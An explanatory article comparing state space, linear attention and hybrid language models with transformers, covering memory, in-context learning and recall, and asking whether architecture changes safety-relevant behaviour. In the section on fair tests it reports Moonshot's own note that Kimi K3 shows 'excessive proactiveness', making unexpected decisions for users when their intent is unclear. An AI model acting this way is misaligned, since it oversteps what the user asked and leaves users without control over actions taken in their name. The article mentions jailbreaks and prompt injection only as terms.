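# Do non-transformer language models behave differently in ways that matter for safety?

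## How do these models differ from transformers, and which ones are in use?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Since the late 2010s nearly all such models have been transformers, in which every layer can draw on each earlier piece through an operation called attention. Attention is precise, but the memory and computation it needs for each new piece grow with the length of the text. State space models, of which Mamba is the best known, and linear attention models replace it with a fixed-size memory. Hybrids use fixed-size memory in most layers and attention in the rest. Kimi K3, a hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the largest open-weight model of 2026 (one whose parameters anyone can download).

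Researchers learned most of what they know about language model safety by studying transformers. That includes how attackers get around a model's refusals, how developers steer a model by adding to its internal activations, and how interpretability researchers trace an answer to its causes. Some of this should also apply to non-transformer models, because much of the network is the same.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

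A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Kimi K3, each vector has 7,168 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each vector and adds it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Transformers, state space models and hybrids all have a residual stream, and most steering and activation-reading methods operate on it.

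A typical layer has a token mixer, which moves information between positions, followed by a feed-forward network, which transforms each position's vector separately. In many recent models, the feed-forward network is a "mixture of experts", a large pool of small networks from which a router picks a few for each token.

Attention and recurrent updates are two kinds of token mixer, and replacing one with the other leaves most of a model's weights alone. Based on the sizes on the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (92 layers with 896 routed experts each), about 2.7 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are in those experts, not in the token mixers. But one token can affect another only through the token mixers, so they carry any influence that an instruction in the first line of a prompt still has on the answer a hundred thousand tokens later.

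Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announcement describes Attention Residuals, a component that retrieves earlier layers' outputs selectively, whereas an ordinary model adds them all up with equal weight. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains how it works. The model's 93 layers are divided into eight blocks. Before each token mixer and each feed-forward step, the model uses learned weights to combine up to nine vectors: the original token vector, the stored summaries of the finished blocks, and the sum so far within the current block. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports a small, consistent gain in quality for about 4% more training cost and 2% more inference cost.

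These changes to the residual path are unrelated to recurrence. DeepSeek V4 has no recurrent layers, and it also modifies its residual path, by a different method. But the two kinds of change often arrive in the same release, so anyone who finds that a steering method fails on K3 will have to work out which of them caused the failure.

### Softmax attention and the KV cache

An attention layer runs many heads side by side, each with its own weights. For every token, a head multiplies the incoming vector by three matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at token t is a weighted average of the values of all tokens up to t:

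o_t = Σ_i w_(t,i) v_i, where w_(t,i) = exp(q_t·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t·k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the key. The dot product q_t·k_i measures how well the current query matches an earlier key. The softmax exponentiates each scaled score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Because of the exponential, a key whose scaled score is eight points above another's gets about 3,000 times its weight, so a head can return a nearly exact copy of one earlier token's value.

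Earlier keys and values do not change as the text goes on, so the model computes each of them once and keeps it in the KV cache. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a close reading of K3's code and technical report in codepointer's newsletter, explains that the model scores the query for token 1,000 against 1,000 keys and the query for token 1,000,000 against a million. Over the whole text, the work grows with the square of the length.

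A transformer uses more resources, but it never overwrites the keys and values it has stored. The fifth token's key and value, for example, stay the same throughout a long conversation, although later text can draw attention weight away from them.

### Mamba and the token-dependent step

Recurrent networks are older than transformers. They read a text one token at a time and carry forward a state, a fixed-size block of numbers that summarises everything so far. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, revived the idea in this form:

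h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t, with output y_t = C_t h_t

The state is h, and x_t is the input at the current token. A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B_t sets how the new input is added, and C_t sets how the layer computes its output from the updated state. Earlier state space models used the same A and B at every position, so they applied the same update rule to a comma as to a password. Mamba computes a step size Δ_t from each token and sets A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where A is a learned negative number for each entry of the state. B_t grows roughly in proportion to Δ_t.

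If A = −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and adds very little of the new token, while a step size of 3 keeps only 5% and writes the new token strongly. How fast earlier text fades therefore depends on the text and can change with each token. Mamba-2, the version used in most hybrids that include Mamba, simplifies A so that a whole head shares one decay rate, which makes it very nearly a form of linear attention.

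### Linear attention and the delta rule

Linear attention starts from the attention formula and drops the softmax. The weight on an earlier value is then the raw dot product q_t·k_i, and this small change allows a rearrangement. The term (q_t·k_i) v_i equals the query multiplied into the matrix k_i v_iᵀ, the outer product of key and value. The matrix does not depend on the query. A head can therefore add up the matrices as the tokens arrive and discard the keys and values themselves:

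S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ, with output o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

The softmax makes this impossible because its exponential and division tie every weight to the current query. Once it is removed, S is the entire memory, and the work per token stays the same however many tokens came before.

The weakness is interference. A query returns a blend of all the stored values, in which a value counts for more the closer its key is to the query. If the keys are all perpendicular to one another, the unwanted values contribute nothing, but a 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 such keys. Past 128 tokens, as codepointer points out, some keys have to overlap, so a query for one value also returns traces of others.

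The delta rule reduces the damage by correcting the state, whereas plain linear attention only adds to it. Suppose the state returns 10 for some key, and the text now pairs that key with 4. (Real values are vectors, but each entry behaves like this.) Plain linear attention adds the 4, so the next read returns 14. The delta rule reads the 10, subtracts it from 4, and writes the difference, −6, so the next read returns 4. A write strength β between 0 and 1 scales the correction. At β = 0.5, the head writes −3 and the next read returns 7.

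The gated version also lets the state decay. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, a paper on compressing these states, write the update as

S_t = D_t S_(t−1) + β_t k_t (v_tᵀ − k_tᵀ D_t S_(t−1))

The retention gate D_t first shrinks the old state. The head then uses the current key to retrieve what the shrunken state stores for that key, subtracts this from the new value, and writes the difference back along the key's direction. This correction does not affect information stored at right angles to the key. That information fades only through the gate, so it can persist for a very long time when the gate is close to one.

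Most current hybrids with linear attention use one of two versions of this rule. Gated DeltaNet, used in the Qwen models, has one gate value per head at each token. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has a separate value for each row of the state, 128 per head in K3, so one row can keep its contents across a whole document while its neighbour loses its contents within a few tokens. K3 also limits the gate so that it cannot reduce a row to less than about 0.7% of its previous contents in a single step. The seventh version of RWKV, an openly developed family of recurrent language models that predates Mamba, uses its own generalised delta rule.

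Transformers replaced older recurrent networks partly because the recurrent networks processed tokens one at a time, which made training slow. The newer updates avoid this because each is linear in the state. K3's code processes 16 tokens at a time using ordinary matrix multiplications, which reduces a million sequential steps to 62,500 and gives the same result as the token-by-token loop.

### How much memory each one keeps

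A linear attention head with keys and values of length 128 keeps a state of 128 by 128, or 16,384, numbers, however long the text is. An uncompressed attention head of the same width stores a key and a value for every token, which is 256 numbers per token. The two heads store the same amount at 64 tokens. At a million tokens, the attention head stores 256 million numbers, about 15,600 times as many as the linear attention head.

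The recurrent head stores fewer numbers, so it retains less information. Anything it produces about a million tokens of text must come from those 16,384 sums. This limits its recall, and hybrids keep some attention to compensate.

The gap in a real model is much smaller. K3's attention layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the keys and values of all 96 heads into 576 numbers per token, compared with 24,576 in an uncompressed layer. codepointer finds that K3's hybrid design takes more memory than an all-MLA version would until the text reaches roughly 2,900 tokens, because the recurrent layers take up a fixed 222 megabytes or so from the first token. The memory used by the MLA layers keeps growing with the text, so the hybrid design can never reduce memory by more than a factor of 93/24, or about 3.9. At K3's full context of about a million tokens, the hybrid needs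 roughly 27 gigabytes of cache, and an all-MLA version would need 105.

A server also needs a separate state for each conversation it is handling. Yao and colleagues found that for Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter hybrid, the states take up more memory than the model's weights at 70 simultaneous requests. Storing the states at lower precision saves memory, but in their tests, simple rounding to 8 bits cut the model's average score on seven benchmarks from 80.6% to 71.9%, and its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 53.7% to 41.0%. At 4 bits the average fell to 12.7%. The errors compound because each update starts from an already rounded state. Their method avoids nearly all of the loss at about 6 bits. But two companies could still serve the same hybrid weights and offer models that follow instructions differently because of a storage choice that users don't see.

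### Hybrids in use

Raschka, a machine-learning writer who documents model architectures, considers the ratio of recurrent to attention layers more informative than the label "hybrid". The table lists this ratio for some of the larger or better-known releases.

| Model | Release | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Recurrent per attention layer | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | 3.8 | about 30 billion |
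| Ling 2.5 | February 2026 | 70 Lightning Attention | 10 | 7 | 1 trillion |
| Qwen3.5 (largest) | February 2026 | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | 3 | 397 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 | 4 | 550 billion |
| Solar Open 2 | July 2026 | 36 KDA | 12 | 3 | 250 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 KDA | 24 | 2.9 | 2.8 trillion |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 34 KDA | 11 | 3.1 | 320 billion |

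Developers count layers differently. NVIDIA counts each feed-forward network in its Nemotron models as a separate layer, so Nemotron 3 Nano's 52 layers include 23 mixtures of experts. Moonshot and Qwen count a token mixer and its feed-forward network together as one layer. Lightning Attention, used in the Ling models, is another form of linear attention.

The layers usually repeat in a short pattern. Qwen3.5 has fifteen blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by an attention layer. K3 uses a similar pattern, with an extra attention layer at the top. The two kinds of layer are less separate than the table suggests, because attention layers compute their keys and values from a residual stream that includes the output of the recurrent layers below. K3's attention layers have no positional encoding, the built-in signal of where a token is in the text. According to codepointer,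 they can do without it because the decay in the KDA layers already indicates how recent a token is.

Moonshot released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Raschka's notes also describe an architectural change. All 69 KDA layers remain, but the other 24 now use sparse attention, in which a learned index picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query and the layer attends only to those. The tokens not picked stay available for later queries.

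Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, written in early 2026, listed Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 as hybrids and said that hybrids seemed to be catching on everywhere at once. In the quarter when K3 launched, 29% of the new models added to the hfviewer model catalogue had linear attention layers, up from almost none a year earlier.

A more recent list, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, is less one-sided. It has 23 entries dated October or November 2026, the latest from 23 November. Five of them contain linear attention or state space layers, and a sixth, from Liquid AI, uses short convolutions, which combine a few neighbouring tokens. Three of the five are new versions of existing hybrids: K3.1 Pro, an NVIDIA vision model on the Nemotron 3 Super backbone, and a fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B by Nous Research. The big releases from Meta, Mistral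 and Tencent that autumn use attention throughout. GLM-5.4 does too, although the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, released three months earlier, uses KDA in most of its layers.

Every 2026 model in the gallery uses some attention. Many older experiments on Mamba used pure state space models, which have no attention layers, so any weaknesses they found may be smaller or absent in a hybrid that keeps attention in a quarter of its layers.

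Models that use attention in every layer also vary. Many limit most of their layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, for instance, has 50 such layers and 10 that attend to the full context. A sliding-window layer also loses distant text, but it drops each token at a set age, whatever the text contains, and keeps the token's key and value exactly until then.

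### Why MiniMax went back

The best-known case against hybrids comes from MiniMax, a Chinese lab that had already built one. Its M1 model used Lightning Attention, as *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) recounts, but M1's successor, M2, released in October 2025, did not. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes M2 as a 62-layer transformer with 229.9 billion parameters and full attention.

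Users asked why MiniMax had returned to full attention for M2. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, answered in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, and the company published a version of the answer under its own name. Both posts focus on production systems, where MiniMax (2025) wrote that efficient attention still had "some way to go" before it would clearly outperform full attention. Neither post rejects efficient attention on principle. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that in MiniMax's tests, the efficient methods badly damaged multi-hop reasoning, the ability to connect clues from different parts of a long document.

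Many readers took this as a verdict against the whole approach, but *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025) objected that MiniMax had said no such thing. Scholak's team had a stake in hybrids succeeding, but later evidence supports the objection. K3, released nine months after M2, uses recurrent layers for three quarters of its stack and, by codepointer's account, ranked fourth of 580 models on the independent Artificial Analysis index. This shows that a hybrid can get close to the frontier, but it does not refute MiniMax's tests, since K3 might have done better still with full attention.

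MiniMax has not returned to recurrence either. Its June 2026 model, M3, uses sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers, and the October successor uses it in all 60. Sparse attention saves computation by reading less of the cache. Unlike recurrence, it does not compress earlier text into a fixed-size state, so for questions about memory and forgetting, sparse attention models belong with transformers.

All of this concerns open-weight models, whose public configuration files list their layers. The leading closed labs do not appear to publish anything comparable for their top models. It is not publicly known whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models Moonshot names as stronger than K3, contains recurrent layers. People usually assume such models are transformers, but outsiders cannot check this.

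### Which behaviours matter, and what a fair test looks like

A behaviour is in-context when it depends on what is in the prompt, with the model's weights unchanged. Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers are in-context. A model may learn a task from examples in the prompt, including a harmful one. It may stop following a developer's instructions after a hundred thousand tokens of other material. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse, and a prompt injection manipulates a model through instructions hidden in a web page or document. All of these require earlier tokens to influence later ones, which happens in the token mixer, so changing the token mixer could plausibly change these behaviours. It could plausibly also affect the methods people use to check or correct a model, which include steering vectors, tools that read activations, and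 monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

Architecture may plausibly affect safety, but this is far from shown. If a hybrid gives in to more jailbreaks than a transformer, the cause may not be its layers, because the two models will usually also differ in training data, size and post-training. For example, K3, the most prominent hybrid, may take unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the user's intent is unclear. Moonshot calls this "excessive proactiveness" and lists it among K3's limitations. The behaviour is relevant to safety, but Moonshot attributes it to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks, and nothing in the description suggests that KDA is the cause.

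Raschka likewise argues that a whole model's speed and quality cannot be credited to its layer schedule without matched ablations. Isolating the effect of architecture requires comparing models that share data, size and training and differ only in architecture. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports something close to this, although both of the architectures it compares are recurrent. In experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA, which has a finer-grained gate, lowered training loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. If changing the gate has that much effect, replacing attention altogether could well have visible effects too, though these experiments tested capabilities and did not measure refusals.

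Comparing K3 with K3.1 Pro would not isolate the effect of architecture, because Moonshot changed the attention layers and the post-training together. The gallery also lists a German-English model that has exactly the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Nano but was trained on different data. Comparing those two could show how much data and training alone can change how often a model refuses. If a hybrid and an unrelated transformer differed by a similar amount, that would be weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

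Even results from a well-matched pair can be ambiguous. If the hybrid twin is worse at finding things in a long prompt, it may miss both a buried safety instruction and a buried jailbreak, so whether it counts as safer depends on which one the tester included. Cost is the more practical obstacle. A developer can train twin models with a few billion parameters, but nobody is likely to train a second Kimi K3 with full attention just to compare refusal rates.

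## Do they learn from examples in the prompt as well as transformers do?

If a prompt reads "cat, cats; box, boxes; city," a language model will usually continue with "cities". Researchers call this in-context learning. The term covers both inferring a rule from examples, as with the plurals, and recalling a specific item, such as one person's number from a long list. Recurrent models can be better at one of these than the other.

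Mamba and similar models infer many rules from examples about as well as transformers do, but they are much worse at recall, and hybrids regain most of the lost recall. A rule can be short no matter how many examples illustrate it, so it may fit in a fixed-size state, whereas a list of phone numbers can't be compressed in this way. Both abilities matter for safety. A model needs recall to find one sentence of a developer's instructions in a long prompt, and many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, depends on the model inferring a pattern.

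### Early comparisons of rule inference

Within months of Mamba's release, two groups compared it with transformers on artificial tasks, training small models from scratch for each task. The simplest task was linear regression. Each prompt gives a series of inputs x with their answers y = w·x, where w is a hidden list of weights, and the model has to predict the answer for a new input. Because w changes from prompt to prompt, the model cannot memorise it during training and has to work it out from the examples.

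Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* that Mamba and transformers both came close to least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem, on prompts of up to 40 examples, the number used in training. S4, a predecessor of Mamba that applies the same update to every token, did far worse. On longer prompts, Mamba's error grew substantially in all three training runs, while two of the three transformer runs barely changed. The researchers also estimated what each model would have answered had it stopped at an earlier layer. In both architectures the answer improved gradually from layer to layer, but with 160 examples Mamba reached a good answer in its middle layers that got worse in later ones.

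Grazzi and colleagues also tested pretrained models on 27 language tasks, such as translating a word into Spanish or naming a country's capital, with five examples of the task in each prompt. The largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, did about as well as the Pythia transformers, which were trained on the same data. This was an easy test of memory because five short examples take up very little text.

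Park, Park and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* and got more mixed results. Mamba matched transformers on standard regression but fell behind on decision trees, where the answer comes from a chain of yes-or-no branches. It did better than transformers on sparse parity, where each input is a list of ten values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of two of them. The model has to work out from the examples which two positions count. A two-layer Mamba learned this task, while transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than guessing.

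Mamba's parity result may depend partly on components other than its recurrent state. A Mamba block also contains a short convolution over neighbouring tokens. When Park and colleagues put a single Mamba block at the bottom of a transformer, the transformer learned parity almost as efficiently as Mamba. They suggest that the convolution may be crucial.

Mamba did worse than transformers on RegBench, where each prompt contains strings from a newly invented formal language and the model must continue them with a valid symbol. After 15 passes through the training data, transformers were right 92.6% of the time and Mamba 69.4%. After 120 passes, transformers reached 98.9% and Mamba 87.8%. Two hybrids scored at least 99.8% at both points. But on GINC, another artificial language test, Mamba scored 87.1% and the transformer 84.2%, with overlapping error ranges, and the hybrids did no better.

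Noise in the prompt also affected the two architectures differently. When 90% of the examples were identical dummies, Mamba was better at ignoring them, but the transformer was better when the dummies varied. So even in 2024 there was no general answer to which architecture learns better from examples. Park and colleagues cautioned that their small, mostly non-language experiments might not carry over to large language models.

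### How Mamba can learn a linear rule

Linear regression is simple enough for mathematicians to work out what a trained layer does. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* that a one-layer Mamba learns to keep a running estimate of the regression weights w in its state and adjust it after each example.

Each token in their setup contains an input x_i and its answer y_i. Mamba computes its write vector B from the current token, and training makes B carry x_i. The layer multiplies B by y_i when it writes, which adds y_i x_i to the state. This product is a noisy estimate of w. If the entries of x are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the average of y_i x_i approaches w as the number of examples grows. At the end of the prompt, the layer computes its read vector C from the new input x_q and outputs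 the dot product of x_q with the estimate.

Written for the part of the state that matters, the update is

h_i = α h_(i−1) + (1 − α) β y_i x_i = h_(i−1) + (1 − α)(β y_i x_i − h_(i−1))

Here α, slightly below 1, is the share of the old estimate kept at each step. β is a scaling constant, close to 2 for long prompts. The second form shows the estimate moving a small step, of size 1 − α, towards what the latest example suggests.

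This closely resembles online gradient descent, a standard way of fitting a model to data that arrive one example at a time. For a squared error of ½(y − h·x)², a true gradient step would add a multiple of (y − h·x)x, which expands to y x − x(x·h). On average, x(x·h) equals h. Replacing x(x·h) with h and scaling the first term by β gives Mamba's update. The layer therefore takes an approximate gradient step that does not use the current estimate's error on the current example.

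The delta rule does make that check. If the key is x and the value is y, a delta-rule layer subtracts its current prediction from y before writing, which is exactly the gradient step. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out this equivalence. The recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 therefore have a built-in way to do online gradient descent, although this does not show that they use it on ordinary text.

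A one-layer transformer trained on the same problem approximates x_q · (1/N) Σ y_i x_i, where N is the number of examples. It uses the same products as Mamba but gives them nearly equal weight, so the order of the examples hardly matters. In Mamba, each example's weight is multiplied by α for every later example. Jiang and colleagues assume that α is 2^(−1/N), which makes the newest example count about twice as much as the oldest. The model did not learn that factor of two, but any α below 1 favours recent examples.

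Favouring recent examples reduces accuracy only slightly here. Jiang and colleagues proved that the expected loss is at most 3d(d+1)/(2N), where d is the number of entries in x and N is the number of examples, and that it falls at the same rate as a transformer's as N grows. For d = 4 and 50 examples, the bound is 0.6, while a model that always answered zero would have a loss of 2. Their simulations stayed below the bound. By the same analysis, S4 fails at this task because its write and read vectors are fixed, so it can add up inputs and answers but never multiplies one by the other.

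The proof covers one layer and straight-line rules. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) extended the theory to curved rules in which the answer depends on the input through one hidden direction. For some curves, such as z³ − 3z, the products y x average out to zero and the simple method learns nothing. Mamba's gate can help because it responds nonlinearly to the answer. This gives some examples more weight than others, so the weighted products may no longer average out to zero. Oh and colleagues proved that a simplified Mamba layer followed by a feed-forward network needs fewer examples than a transformer with linear attention, and about as many as one with softmax attention.

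In both analyses, the state accumulates an estimate of the rule rather than storing the examples. After 50 examples, Jiang and colleagues' model can predict the answer for a new input, but it cannot reliably reproduce the seventeenth example.

### Why a fixed state cannot copy arbitrarily long text

Suppose a recurrent model reads a text and then has to repeat it. Once it has finished reading, everything it writes depends only on its state. If the state can take only 1,024 values (10 bits), the model can produce at most 1,024 different outputs. There are 2,048 possible sequences of eleven coin flips, so the model must get at least half of them wrong.

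Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues stated this in general form in *Repeat After Me* (2024). With a vocabulary of D tokens, there are D^L texts of length L. A model whose state can take |S| values can copy at most |S| of them, so its accuracy on random text is at most |S|/D^L. Adding parameters does not raise this limit unless the state grows too. A transformer avoids the limit because its KV cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues showed that a two-layer transformer can copy by finding the previous occurrence of the last few tokens and repeating the token that followed, much as the induction circuits in real transformers do.

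A fixed-size state limits how much text a model can store, but the limit is high. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each has room for about 2,000 tokens. The recurrent layers of Kimi K3 hold around 222 megabytes, enough by the same arithmetic for more than 100 million tokens, or about a hundred times the longest text K3 accepts. In practice, interference keeps a linear attention layer from packing its state this efficiently, but lack of space still cannot explain why a model would forget a phone number after two pages.

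Jelassi and colleagues also found signs of problems other than space. They trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba. When models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer than that. The transformers' accuracy declined gradually, and one with a specially designed positional encoding copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

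They then gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both families were trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, and Mamba was slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so overall quality does not explain the result. The larger Mamba models' states also had enough bits to store the texts they failed to copy.

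Putting the question before the text favoured the recurrent models. Small ones trained on this task alone then found the answer even in texts much longer than those in training. When the question comes first, a model can ignore whatever is irrelevant to it, so it needs very little memory.

### Where recall fails in practice

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found that asking the question first does not fix recall in large pretrained models, though it should also work there if space were the main problem. They tested two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a phone book, naming the person at the start of the prompt. Accuracy still fell steadily as the phone book grew.

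They then put the word "target" in front of the right entry. This more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books, even though the model still had to remember the same amount, ten digits, until the end.

The difference lay in the step size, which controls how strongly Mamba writes each token into its state. Yarden and colleagues ran the same phone book with and without the extra word. When they copied the step sizes for the correct number's ten digits from the version with the word into the version without it, accuracy rose almost as high as with the word. Copying them the other way lowered accuracy to what it was without the word. Increasing the step sizes on those digits brought accuracy close to 100%. The state could therefore hold the number, but the model had not written it strongly enough.

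Each layer computes its step size from its current vector for the token. The layer can write the right number strongly only if that vector already shows that the entry matches the name in the question, which may have appeared thousands of tokens earlier. Using simple classifiers trained on the vectors, Yarden and colleagues found that this information took nearly ten layers to become fully readable without the extra word, and one or two with it. The step sizes took several more layers to reflect it, and many of the layers where writing mattered most came before that point. An attention layer doesn't have this problem because it can look back at the original entry when it answers.

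Jelassi and colleagues show with small models that a recurrent network can learn to use a question that comes first. Yarden and colleagues show that two much larger recurrent networks did not learn to do this reliably from general pretraining. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the training data or Mamba's design contributes more to the failure.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how quickly different architectures learn recall during ordinary pretraining. The study trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, nearly all on a trillion tokens, under unusually well-matched conditions. The recurrent models (Mamba-2 and improved versions of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet) had equal memory and saw identical batches of data. The test prompt gives five people's birth years in plain sentences separated by unrelated Wikipedia text, and the model must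 recall the first person's. Guessing among the five years would score 20%.

| Tokens of unrelated text | 8B transformers | 8B recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% (better of two) | at most 50.2% |

At 1.3 billion parameters the gap appears sooner, with the weakest recurrent model already down to 72.5% at 500 tokens. Recurrent models do learn this skill, since larger ones do better, but they learn it far more slowly than transformers. They fell behind even though the setup favoured them. The smaller recurrent models had trained for more steps than the transformers, and on texts three or four times as long.

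Five names and five years fit easily in these models' states, so Allen-Zhu suggests that the difficulty is in learning to retain them. Because the question comes last, a recurrent model must keep ordinary facts intact as it reads on, before it knows which ones it will need. A transformer keeps every token, so it does not have to learn this. The explanation is plausible and fits Yarden and colleagues' results, but Allen-Zhu did not test it directly. Much longer training or better data might narrow the gap.

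Standard benchmarks don't show the problem because they mostly test what a model has stored in its weights, and recurrent models are strong at that. An 8-billion-parameter version of Gated DeltaNet averaged 67.9 on 13 knowledge and common-sense tests, and a matched transformer averaged 67.1. But with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the Gated DeltaNet model found the birth year 68.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the transformer.

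Some tests of recall miss it too. In the common needle-in-a-haystack test, a model has to find one artificial sentence about a "special magic number" in a long text. Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet models scored 100% on one version at 8,000 tokens, twice the length they had trained on. The odd wording probably helps by marking the sentence as worth keeping, as the word "target" does in the phone book. A high score on this test is weak evidence of how well a model remembers an ordinary sentence.

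Transformers can fail in these ways too. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, a standard 1.3-billion-parameter transformer found the birth year only 39.8% of the time. Adding Canon layers, small components that mix each token with the three before it, raised this to 93.1%. At 5,000 tokens, beyond the length used in training, standard transformers of every size scored below 3%. Smaller design choices can therefore account for part of the apparent difference between attention and recurrence.

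The delta rule may be another example. It reduces interference, so it should improve recall. Wang and colleagues found that pure Gated DeltaNet models scored much higher on recall than gated linear attention, which lacks the delta rule (0.356 against 0.144, out of 1). Allen-Zhu gave both the same memory and Canon layers and found no consistent advantage. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, Gated DeltaNet was well behind at 3 billion parameters (54.9% against 71.4%) and slightly ahead at 8 billion.

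### How much recall comes back with attention

A small amount of attention can be enough for a simple task. Park and colleagues had models memorise 32 pairs of random vectors, then return the partner of each vector they were shown. A four-layer Mamba had an average squared error of 0.15. Adding a single attention step in the middle of the network reduced the error to about 0.00006.

Wang and colleagues trained 72 language models with six kinds of recurrent layer and several ratios of recurrent to attention layers. They measured recall with RULER, a set of tests in which models must find and combine information in long texts. The table gives average scores for the four kinds of recurrent layer with meaningful recall results. The third column shows how much of the gap between the purely recurrent models and a transformer each ratio closes.

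| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Average recall score | Share of gap closed | Score with Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0.256 | 0% | 0.356 |
| 24 | 0.338 | 49% | 0.341 |
| 12 | 0.340 | 50% | 0.352 |
| 6 | 0.390 | 80% | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 84% | 0.436 |
| Attention only | 0.423 | 100% | – |

Scores on ordinary language tasks stayed between 0.472 and 0.480 as the share of attention layers rose from zero to one in four. A developer who looked only at those scores would see little reason to include attention.

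The averages hide large differences between types of recurrent layer. With three recurrent layers per attention layer, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the transformer, while the gated linear attention hybrid reached only 0.332. RetNet, whose state decays at a fixed rate regardless of the text, had almost no recall even with attention layers added. Lightning Attention, the recurrent layer in Ling 2.5, uses the same kind of fixed decay, but Ling 2.5 may still have good recall because it is hundreds of times larger than any model in the study.

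The Gated DeltaNet hybrid's lead over the transformer came largely from the simplest test, finding a single item, where the hybrid scored 0.875 and the transformer 0.559. The transformer was ahead at picking the right item among several similar ones (0.332 against 0.293) and at answering questions about a text (0.412 against 0.300). These are small models, with at most 1.3 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, and the transformer's scores are low. The study shows that recall depends on attention much more than general language ability does, but we can't determine the right ratio for a frontier model from it.

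The best-matched comparison at a larger scale comes from Moonshot, which developed Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares three designs, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens: one with full attention in every layer, one that combines Gated DeltaNet with attention, and Kimi Linear, which has three KDA layers for every attention layer. The full-attention model uses MLA, as K3's attention layers do.

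| Model | RULER, 128,000 tokens | MMLU-Pro, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 81.3 | 47.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 80.5 | 47.9 |
| Kimi Linear | 84.3 | 51.0 |

MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning. Kimi Linear scored highest on both measures, so replacing three quarters of the attention layers did not reduce average long-context performance in this comparison. The two hybrids differed from each other more than the Gated DeltaNet hybrid differed from full attention, which again suggests that the choice of recurrent layer matters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* provides some independent support, reporting that switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA raised scores by 5 points on a version of MMLU-Pro and by 2 to 4 points on extracting information from text.

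Moonshot had an interest in showing that its own design worked, and a model can have a good RULER average and still have weak spots, as Wang and colleagues' models did. But the result makes it hard to argue that hybrids in general have poor recall.

### Which differences remain in hybrids

The severe failures occur in purely recurrent models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 are unlikely to lose a birth year after 2,000 tokens, since a quarter of their layers have direct access to the sentence containing it. Findings about pure Mamba that depend on its poor recall therefore need retesting before anyone applies them to these models, whether they make Mamba look safer or less safe.

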